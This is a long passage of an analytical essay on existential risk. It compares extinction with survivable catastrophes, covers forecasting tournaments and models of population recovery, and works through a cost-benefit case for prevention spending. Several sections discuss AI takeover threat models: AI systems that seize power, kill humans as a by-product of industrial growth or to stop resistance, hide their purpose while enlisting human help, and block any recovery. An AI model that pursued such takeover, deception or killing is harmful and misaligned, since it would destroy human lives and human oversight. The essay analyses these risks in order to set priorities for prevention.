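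An invented example illustrates the first two mistakes. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction in every century. Its chance of lasting a thousand centuries is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Removing this century's risk completely would leave the chance at about 1 in 23,000, because the other 999 centuries would still be dangerous. Anyone who credits today's precaution with saving the whole thousand centuries has overlooked that later risk.

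Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, reaches a stranger result from a simple model. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. If we get through this one, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v ÷ r

Suppose every century carries the same extinction risk, r, and a century of human life is worth v. If we survive this century, the expected value of the future is v ÷ r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises our chance of survival by f × r, so the benefit is f × r × (v ÷ r), or f × v. The risk cancels out because a higher risk in every century also lowers the expected value of the future. Eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

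According to a summary of the 2023 paper, Thorstad considers only events that kill everyone, but the same model can be used to calculate k. Extinction destroys value equal to v ÷ r. A war that kills 99% of people, ruining this century but leaving later ones unaffected, destroys 0.99v. So k is 1 ÷ (0.99 × r), which is about 5 if the risk is 20% a century and about 100 if it is 1%, both far below 1.3 million.

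One way to recover the huge figures is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, k would be about 10,000. Thorstad thinks the evidence for the hypothesis is weak, but it can matter even if it is unlikely. With a 1% chance of that outcome and a 99% chance of a permanent risk of 20% per century, the expected k is still a little over 100, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case.

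*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the future could be immensely valuable even if risk never falls. Advanced technology might let us create huge numbers of happy digital minds quickly, so even a brief future could contain far more well-being than the present. The paper also appeals to the chance, however small, of infinite value. That argument is too extreme to be useful here, because if any chance of infinite value counts, k is no longer a number anyone can use in a budget, and the smallest possible effect on extinction risk outweighs everything else. Philosophers call letting such tiny probabilities decide what to do "fanaticism". The argument from a 1% chance is much more moderate, and I see no comparable way to dismiss it.

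### Whether the survivors' descendants catch up

Parfit assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people would still have most of the future he was counting. Thorstad likewise says in *High Risk, Low Reward* that civilization would likely be rebuilt. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) grant the total utilitarian's ethics but question this assumption about population.

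They ask where a donor who counts all generations equally should give. U is the number of people now alive and W is the number of present and future people combined, each as a share of what it would be without a catastrophe. U₀ and W₀, the values without a catastrophe, are therefore both 1, and Uᵢ and Wᵢ are the shares left after catastrophe i.

1. Governments care about people now alive. They spend on each risk until the last dollar does equal good everywhere, so the worse a catastrophe is for the living, the more they have already spent on it and the less an extra dollar reduces its probability.
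2. The donor has a small budget and cares about W. The good her dollar does is the cut in probability it buys, multiplied by the long-run loss it averts.
3. By the first step, the cut in probability is inversely proportional to the short-run loss. The value of her dollar is therefore proportional to (Wᵢ − W₀) ÷ (Uᵢ − U₀), the long-run loss divided by the short-run loss.

Extinction takes everything in both the short run and the long run, so its ratio of long-run loss to short-run loss is 1. If a catastrophe kills half of humanity but the population recovers and the long-run loss is only 1%, the ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, and a dollar spent preventing extinction does fifty times as much good as one spent preventing the catastrophe. If the population instead stays half as large as it would have been for the rest of history, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1, and the donor has no reason to favor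 preventing extinction.

This ratio differs from k, which is how many times as bad extinction is as the catastrophe. In the first case k is 100, and in the second it is 2. The ratio is 1 in the second case because governments have already bought more of the cheap protection against extinction. Another dollar therefore lowers the risk of extinction only half as much as it would lower the risk of the catastrophe, which offsets extinction being twice as bad.

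Parfit's ordering depends on recovery for a related reason. For someone who counts all lives, the gap between peace and the 99% war is the share of the future that the war destroys, and the gap between the war and extinction is the share that remains. The second gap is larger only if the survivors and their descendants keep more than half of the future that peace would have brought. Since they would start with 1% of the population, that would require a substantial recovery.

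Whether they would depends on how many children people choose to have, and Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of that choice.

In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe, each survivor has more land and other resources, so people grow richer and have more children until the population returns to its old limit. Of the three models, only this one clearly supports Parfit, but it fits modern history poorly because birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. Alexandrie and Eden think it could become relevant again if evolution favors people who want large families, or if AI drives growth until energy or land runs short.

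In the social-norm model, families aim for whatever size their culture considers ideal, regardless of wages. If half the population dies, then until the norms change, the population stays at half the size it would otherwise have been. The ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.

In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern birth rates, a catastrophe has two opposing effects on births. Survivors are richer and can afford more children. But labor is scarce and wages are high, so parents give up more income for time spent raising children and may have fewer. With standard values for the model's parameters, the population partly recovers from a catastrophe that kills less than about 13% of people. After a larger one, the losses grow. The ratio of long-run loss to initial loss is highest when about 35% die. A forum post on the published chapter puts that peak at just under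 2.4, which implies a long-run population more than 80% smaller. The poster drafted the post with an AI model. Alexandrie and Eden warn against concluding more from this than that preventing some catastrophes could be worth more per dollar than preventing extinction.

Population recovery also depends on whether a catastrophe destroys capital as well as people. Alexandrie distinguishes a pandemic, which leaves factories and farmland intact, from an asteroid strike or a war that destroys both. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. Wages stay the same, people have as many children as they would have had without the war, and in the economic models nothing returns the population to its earlier level.

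The effect on k is large. The table shows k for a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and for one that kills half.

| What counts, and what happens afterwards | k if 99% die | k if half die |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 1.01 | 2 |
| All lives count; the population never catches up | 1.01 | 2 |
| All lives count; the long-run loss is 1% | 100 | 100 |
| All lives count; full recovery, with 10¹⁶ future lives | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |

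A total utilitarian who expects no catching up has the same k as someone who ignores future generations. They would rank measures in the same way but disagree about how much to spend, since the utilitarian thinks both disasters are vastly worse.

There are good reasons not to take the second row as a forecast, since it assumes that today's patterns of family life will hold for as long as humanity lasts. Cultural norms can change within a few generations, and if the damaged and undamaged worlds eventually reached the same population limit, the gap between them would disappear. Alexandrie and Eden mention cloning and mind-uploading as developments that could overturn the models. They also calculate that, if the Barro-Becker model held forever, $100 spent on malaria nets together with matching investment would save about 1,000 times as many lives in the long run as $100 spent on biosecurity.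 They don't endorse this figure, but it suggests how heavily the results depend on assuming that the model holds forever.

One problem with the cost-effectiveness ratio is that it assumes governments already spend sensibly on every risk, at least from the point of view of people now alive. If they neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, cheap ways of preventing it remain, and a dollar spent on them does more good than the ratio implies. The forum post on the chapter adds that real measures rarely target a single level of severity. Pandemic preparedness reduces the chance of mild, catastrophic and extinction-level outbreaks together. This overlap narrows the difference between measures but doesn't show which is better.

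Even so, a modest doubt about recovery is enough to bring k down from the millions. Suppose the survivors of a catastrophe have a 90% chance of recovering with a 1% long-run loss and a 10% chance of never recovering, which would lose almost the whole future. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9% of the future, so k is about 9. If the chance of never recovering is 1%, k is about 50. A larger future doesn't change these figures, because it increases the loss from extinction and the loss from a failed recovery in the same proportion. For someone who counts all future lives equally, k can never exceed 1 divided by the probability that the survivors never recover.

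## How often an AI catastrophe would be final

A catastrophe is final if nobody survives it, or if the survivors never rebuild or never regain control of their own future. Once a catastrophe has happened, the chance that it is existential is therefore

P(existential) = P(no survivors) + P(survivors) × P(survivors never recover)

This quantity equals 1 − Q in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, where Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent outcome. It also covers an AI takeover that kills few people, provided the takeover itself counts as the catastrophe and "recovery" includes winning power back.

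Suppose a nuclear war has a 2% chance of killing everyone, and any survivors have a 10% chance of never recovering. The chance that the war is existential is then 2% + 98% × 10%, or 11.8%, and most of that comes from failed recovery. Forecasters have paid far more attention to extinction than to failed recovery.

### Forecasts of mass death and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and tried to change each other's minds. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organizers rewarded participants for correctly guessing what the others would forecast.

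Participants gave separate probabilities for catastrophe (more than 10% of humans dying within five years) and extinction (the population falling below 5,000). Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the median forecasts for AI. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives those for nuclear weapons, and *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives those for all causes combined. Dividing each extinction forecast by the matching catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

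| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, according to superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
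| All causes, according to experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| All causes, according to superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. Which danger they should call worse therefore depends on the loss ratio k. Setting the two totals equal, with extinctions taken out of the catastrophe figures, gives

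3.93 + 0.074k = 1.75 + 0.38k

and k comes to about 7. Below that nuclear weapons are the greater danger, and above it AI is. Someone who counts only people now alive has a k above 7 only if the typical survivable catastrophe kills less than about 14% of humanity, so she would usually worry more about nuclear war. A longtermist who took the same forecasts at face value would usually worry more about AI.

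Scott Alexander suggests on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that AI scored so high on extinction because an AI system, unlike a war or a disease, could deliberately go after the survivors. Getting the population below 5,000 is very hard, because some people live on remote islands or in other places that a war or a disease may never reach.

The share also rises with time. For AI experts it is 6% for catastrophes by 2030, 22% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. For superforecasters it is 1%, 4% and 18%. Participants seem to have expected early AI disasters to be survivable and more capable systems to be more likely to cause extinction. On these forecasts, an official planning only to 2030 is dealing almost entirely with disasters that leave survivors, unless AI has advanced faster than people expected in 2022.

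These shares are less reliable than they look. First, dividing one median by another may not give any actual forecaster's view. Suppose three experts put catastrophe at 5%, 12% and 40%, and extinction at 4%, 0.6% and 3%, respectively. The medians are 12% and 3%, which gives a share of 25%, but the experts' own shares are 80%, 5% and 7.5%. Second, an extinction drawn out over decades would count in the extinction question but perhaps not in the catastrophe question, since the deaths might never reach 10% within five years.

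Participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts also gave lower figures. Among the top fifth, the share was about 5% for superforecasters and 8% for AI experts, but those groups had only 16 and 5 members. Nobody knows whether this skill carries over to predicting events in 2100. Superforecasters also had an advantage in the guessing, because they are a small social group who had already spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

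Alexander raised a different doubt, that the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million, but a 2023 leak suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, recalled that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. But when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their forecasts.

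The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do, and much less about whether anyone would build it. In a follow-up survey, participants considered a world in which, by 2070, cheap AI could fully replace human labor. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so faster progress alone wouldn't have brought the two groups together.

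In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a new panel about catastrophe, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then. The chances of a catastrophe by 2050 are 5% and 1%, respectively. These forecasts concern mass death, not extinction, so they can't replace the 2022 shares. If a quarter of AI catastrophes still led to extinction, the 10% would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction.

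Other surveys combine outcomes that have to be separate in the chain. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The same paper reports that the median answer to a very similar question was between 40% and 60% among the audience at a Harvard event, though people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. None of these figures separates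 the probability that people die from the probability that they survive without power.

### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, starts from a takeover that has already succeeded. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which dates from 2025, he guesses that about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that literal extinction is about 25% likely. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he does show how he reaches the numbers:

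1. AI systems that held all the power and had no reason to keep humans alive would probably cause everyone's death, most likely as a by-product of their own industrial growth.
2. Keeping humans alive would be extremely cheap. It would probably delay that growth by less than a month and cost less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use.
3. He thinks it 85% likely that the systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, because they cared a little themselves or because some other civilization would reward them for it. He puts the chance that such a motive exists and is strong enough at about 70%.
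4. After allowing for stronger motives, and for systems that don't want to grow quickly, he puts extinction through industrial growth at 15%. He adds roughly 5% for extinction during the takeover itself and 4% for systems that actively want people dead, and rounds the total to 25%.

In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The overall expected share is 25% + 75% × 35%, or about half.

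Nearly all of the argument depends on the third step. A commenter on a forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that someone with a slight preference for something doesn't normally give it a slight share of their resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of his pantry with apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might still be a whole galaxy, so a system that only slightly preferred human survival could easily find a better use for it. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means caring enough to give up that billionth. He thinks such kindness is fairly natural, and points out that even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter answered that human habits are a poor guide to AI systems trained by trial and error.

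A commenter on the original post accepted the logic but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing 85% with that figure makes extinction by far the most likely result of a takeover. This is close to the position of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt finds it implausible that everyone's death is overwhelmingly likely, and says he hasn't found the replies to his counterarguments very compelling. The disagreement is about the motives of systems that don't exist yet, and no survey or experiment has come close to settling it.

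Levin disagrees with Greenblatt on this point and thinks an intermediate death toll is the least likely outcome. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number in captivity. By his figures, if the death toll passes 1%, there is a 78% chance (29 ÷ 37) that nearly everyone dies. If AI systems take over, he expects about 89% of people to die.

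His main reason is that people would resist. Survivors of a partial slaughter would be dangerous to the AI systems responsible, so either humans defeat the systems early or the systems have a reason to kill the survivors. He adds that defenses tend to hold for a while and then fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals and the death rate jumps. He also compares the problem to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill roughly a third or a half.

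The comparison with airliners is weaker than the point about resistance. Passengers on one aircraft all suffer the same crash, but eight billion people are spread across the planet, so a disaster in one region can leave another untouched. An adversary that faces resistance, however, has a reason to reach survivors in every region. Levin's pattern therefore seems more plausible for a conflict with AI systems than for a pathogen that a terrorist designs with AI help, since a pathogen has no goal of preventing the survivors' recovery.

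In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a project at RAND, an American policy research organization, on whether AI could cause human extinction. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that it couldn't happen by accident in any of the scenarios they studied. An AI system would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems needed to cause it, get help from people while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after human society had collapsed.

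Vermeer also points out that a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

RAND's conclusion is reassuring about misuse, accidents and failed takeovers, where at least one of the four conditions would probably be missing. It is less reassuring about a successful takeover. AI systems that already ran the world would have met most of the conditions, and the main open question would be whether they would aim to kill people. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that such systems could take as long as they liked, because humanity would probably never regain control once it had lost it.

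### Whether survivors would recover

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, complained in 2023 that people confuse his estimate of the chance of dying with his estimate of the chance of a bad future. Grey and Segerie list his forecast of AI doom as 46%. That is his probability that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. His probability that most humans die in the same period is 20%.

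Even if all of those mass-death outcomes were also irreversibly bad futures, most people would still survive in 26 of the 46 percentage points. A forecast that counted only deaths would therefore miss more than half of the risk that worries him. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, so he thinks about half of takeovers would leave most of humanity alive. He also warns that his numbers change from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

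Under the 2022 tournament's definition, those survivors would count towards a catastrophe only if more than 10% of humanity had also died. The tournament's shares therefore cover only the first term of the chain. Past disasters provide a little evidence about the second term for wars and pandemics, but hardly any for takeovers.

According to Alexander, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population over several decades. Humanity recovered from both. That is some reason to expect recovery from a disaster of similar size, but two cases are weak evidence about what would happen if 90% of people died within a few years, when the survivors might also lose the factories, power grids and specialists that everyone now depends on. Thorstad thinks survivors would likely rebuild civilization even then. A complete recovery would also require the population to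 grow back, and some economic models of family size give reason to doubt that it would.

To recover from a war, survivors mostly need food, tools and knowledge, and there may be no one trying to stop them. They can fail and try again as long as they survive. After an AI takeover, the systems that defeated humanity would still be there. Any serious recovery would threaten them, and they would probably be better at detecting and preventing it than people would be at organizing it. More time wouldn't help the survivors much if the systems kept improving.

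Not every AI catastrophe with survivors is like this. Alexander infers that the tournament's forecasters thought AI more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone, and he gives three ways AI could leave survivors. Humans might fight a war against AI and win. An AI system might help to cause a disaster without being able to kill everyone, for example by assisting terrorists. Or AI might defeat humanity and let people go on living in some form. The survivors would be free to rebuild in the first two cases, much as they would be after a nuclear war, but not in the third.

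The table shows how much this matters, using invented figures for the chance that survivors never recover.

| Chance that nobody survives | Chance that the catastrophe is final if survivors have a 10% chance of never recovering | Chance that it is final if they have a 90% chance of never recovering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 91% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 92.5% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

The chance of extinction greatly affects how likely the catastrophe is to be final in the middle column, which might describe a war, but has very little effect in the last column, which might describe a takeover. Moving from Greenblatt's estimate of 25% to one near Yudkowsky and Soares's would raise the chance that a takeover is final by only a few percentage points.

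A single figure for how often an "AI catastrophe" would be final averages over both AI-assisted pandemics and takeovers. Suppose a pandemic has an 11% chance of being final and a takeover has a 92.5% chance. The average is about 19% if one AI catastrophe in ten is a takeover, and about 52% if half are. Forecasters who agree about what would happen in each scenario could therefore still disagree by a factor of nearly three because they expect a different mix.

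### Smaller harms that add up

The chain so far begins with one large event, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe could also build up from many smaller harms. She contrasts this "accumulative" hypothesis with the more familiar "decisive" one, in which a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports that she compares the accumulative process to slowly boiling a frog, with AI-related harms gradually weakening a society's resilience until a critical event triggers irreversible collapse.

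On this view the final event may be ordinary. Suppose a severe shock, such as a long failure of several countries' power grids, has a 20% chance of happening in a given decade. If a healthy society would have a 1% chance of collapsing permanently under that shock, the total risk is 0.2%. If years of fraud, cyberattacks and lost trust in institutions had raised that 1% to 10%, the total would be 2%. Someone who studied only the grid failure would not see why the risk had grown tenfold, and none of the earlier harms would have looked existential at the time.

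In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the general public said 35%. The most commonly expected sources were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a chance of about 25% that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, and expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

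These forecasts make the individual harms look likely, but they don't show that the harms combine in the way the hypothesis needs. Societies also repair damage. A country that suffers a serious cyberattack may build better defenses, which reduce the harm from the next one. The risks accumulate only if damage builds up faster than people repair it, in several places at once. Kasirzadeh says there is "no inherent reason" to think her hypothesis less likely than the decisive view, though she acknowledges that it needs more support. The lack of a reason to rank it lower is not much evidence that the two are equally likely.

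These smaller harms might be what Ord's *The Precipice* calls existential risk factors, which raise the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one themselves. His leading example is a war between great powers. It might kill only a small share of humanity, but it could push countries to build dangerous weapons and destroy the trust they need to control those weapons.

One objection is that almost anything can be called a risk factor. Poor schools leave voters less able to judge policy, and lack of sleep makes officials more prone to mistakes in a crisis. Both presumably raise existential risk by some tiny amount. If a tiny increase were enough, every social problem would qualify, and the label would not help anyone set priorities.

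The remedy is to ask how large the effect is. Suppose the total existential risk this century is 5%, and that preventing a great-power war would lower it to 4.5%, while better sleep for officials would lower it to 4.9999%. War and poor sleep would both be risk factors, but preventing the war would reduce the risk by 5,000 times as much. We would also have to compare what each costs to change. Even if an AI-enabled fraud wave is a risk factor, it could be an important or a trivial one.

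Even the direction of the effect can be unclear. Some forecasters on the institute's panel expected smaller AI disasters to serve as warnings and prompt protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. If they are right, a harm that looks like a risk factor might make the worst outcomes less likely. A single cyberattack could both weaken a society's institutions and persuade its government to regulate AI, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

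The gradual loss of control that Sienicki and Sienicki describe need not involve a collapse. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks humanity could lose all its power and go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or through this slower route, and that this could be more likely than not. That estimate is far above most of the survey medians, but it shows why a gradual process can't simply be counted as a survivable harm. People who expect the slow route to end in extinction would place it in the first term of the chain, while those who expect humans to live on without power would place it in the second.

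### What the estimates do to people's priorities

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about his numbers should change what people do. He thinks someone who learned that a takeover would kill 90% of people rather than 25%, or cause extinction in 90% of cases rather than 10%, probably shouldn't act very differently. Humanity would lose control of its future either way, and he expects that future to be much less good. Levin gives very different probabilities but agrees that for most worldviews the difference wouldn't guide action.

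Christiano takes a similar position, though he thinks it matters whether the chance that everyone literally dies is 10%, 50% or 90%. He says the difference doesn't matter very much for his own priorities. A world run by AI systems that care little about humans already seems bad enough to him, and he hasn't thought deeply about how many people would survive in it.

The table of invented figures shows why they can say this. If survivors of a takeover would almost never regain control, the death toll hardly affects the chance of a permanent loss. But this reasoning works only for someone who regards permanent loss of control as nearly as bad as extinction. It also applies only to takeovers, so it doesn't justify dismissing the difference between a nuclear war that kills half of humanity and one that kills everyone.

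Participants in the 2022 tournament agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organizers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers, both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI, even though superforecasters put the probability of extinction by AI well below 1%. But when the survey after the tournament asked participants to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was spending nothing on any of the dangers, superforecasters gave more to nuclear weapons than to AI. Hadshar and the institute suggest that superforecasters saw AI as currently underfunded but thought it should receive less than nuclear weapons overall.

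Vermeer also sees little practical difference for AI safety research. He thinks it makes sense to invest in it even for people who don't believe AI could cause extinction, because responsible development also reduces lesser harms that are more certain to occur. But he opposes stopping AI development altogether, because people care a great deal about its benefits.

For someone who counts only people now alive, Greenblatt's two figures are much further apart than he suggests. In a world of 8 billion people, a takeover that kills 25% of them on average means 2 billion deaths, and one that kills 90% means 7.2 billion. If she cares mainly about deaths, preventing the second is worth 3.6 times as much to her. Greenblatt also mentions that some efforts could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if AI systems still took over in the end. A longtermist would see little reason to fund those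 efforts, but someone who counts only people now alive might make them a high priority.

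## How much governments should spend on prevention

Governments commonly judge a safety measure by cost-benefit analysis, which compares the measure's cost with the money value of its benefits, including lives saved. The method doesn't require any view about future generations. Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and conclude that the United States should spend much more on preventing all three even if future generations don't matter.

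US agencies put a price on saving lives with the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

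### From a 17% risk to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley's calculation has seven steps:

1. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, 17% a century comes to about 1.85% a decade.
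3. Since at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people would die in such a catastrophe, each American's risk of dying in one this decade is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. Allowing for people who die of something else first brings it to about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
4. They propose a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion, and they assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
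5. That would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, it saves 181,500 lives on average.
6. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
7. To be cautious, they assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that federal guidance recommends, means dividing by 1.07¹⁰, or about 1.97. The benefit falls to $646 billion.

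The programme returns about $1.60 for every dollar spent. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the years of life saved. That share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test even if the government ignores everyone born later.

The last four steps do not use the 17% figure. The benefit depends on how much the programme cuts the risk, and the level of risk matters only because it limits how large that cut can be. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about 5% of the decade's 1.85% risk. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove more than half of it to have the same effect.

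### Which inputs carry the result

Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk, and that it is more reasonable to value a life at $11.8 million and use a 3% discount rate. With all three changes, the programme returns more than $20 per dollar spent.

| Change to the cautious inputs | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| None | $1.60 |
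| Discount rate of 3% instead of 7% | $2.40 |
| $11.8 million a life instead of $7 million | $2.70 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points instead of 0.1 | $8.10 |
| All three | $20 |

The assumed cut in risk affects the result most and has the least evidence behind it. Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life from wages and purchases, but nobody has data on how often such a programme prevents the deaths of 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit everything we knew in 2025, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. With the cautious inputs, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or in about 1 world in 1,600. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points is a much stronger claim, because it means removing more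 than a quarter of the decade's risk.

Ord objected that officials usually disapprove of cost-benefit analyses that rest a large funding decision on a speculative guess. Thornley answered that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but people who favour a programme may make biased guesses about it, and parts of it could do harm. Thornley and Shulman acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the measures against nuclear war.

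According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can say how likely it is. That supports doing something, but officials still have to decide how large the margin should be.

The result also depends on the value placed on a life. If the government instead values each year of healthy life at $100,000, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health analysts often cite, the cautious version of the programme fails the cost-benefit test, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still pass.

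### What the figures imply for AI alone

The costs add up to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. Defenses against pandemics make up about $300 billion, including $122 billion for an observatory that would monitor wastewater and waterways for new pathogens. Nuclear measures and AI safety would each get up to $10 billion. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates but only about 3% of the cost.

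The pandemic measures have a simpler justification. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth 0.2% of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. The government can thus justify more than nine tenths of the programme by the cost of a disaster that has already happened, without considering extinction or even the deaths of billions.

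AI has no such precedent, but the sum is small enough that a tiny effect would justify it. If a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion pays for itself by cutting the risk by

10 ÷ 646 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0016 percentage points

or about 1 chance in 65,000. Ord's 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1.05% a decade, so the money would have to remove roughly one part in 700 of it.

Even a skeptic could accept spending $10 billion on prevention. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.05% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. Extinction would kill every American rather than five in nine, so the spending would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.0009 percentage points. That is just under 2% of the superforecasters' risk for a decade, and somewhat more if they expect most of the danger to come late in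 the century.

The two break-even points differ by a factor of 1.8, which is the loss ratio k for someone who counts only living people and compares extinction with a catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of 9 billion. An official using cost-benefit analysis would hardly need to know which of the two the AI programme prevents, as long as she believed that it reduces the risk slightly.

### Whether a longtermist government would do much more

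Shulman and Thornley claim that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad morally. They give two reasons. First, the best measures against existential risk also save present lives at low cost, so both governments would fund AI safety, better laboratory security and the pathogen observatory. Second, once a government has funded the best measures, each further dollar reduces the risk by much less.

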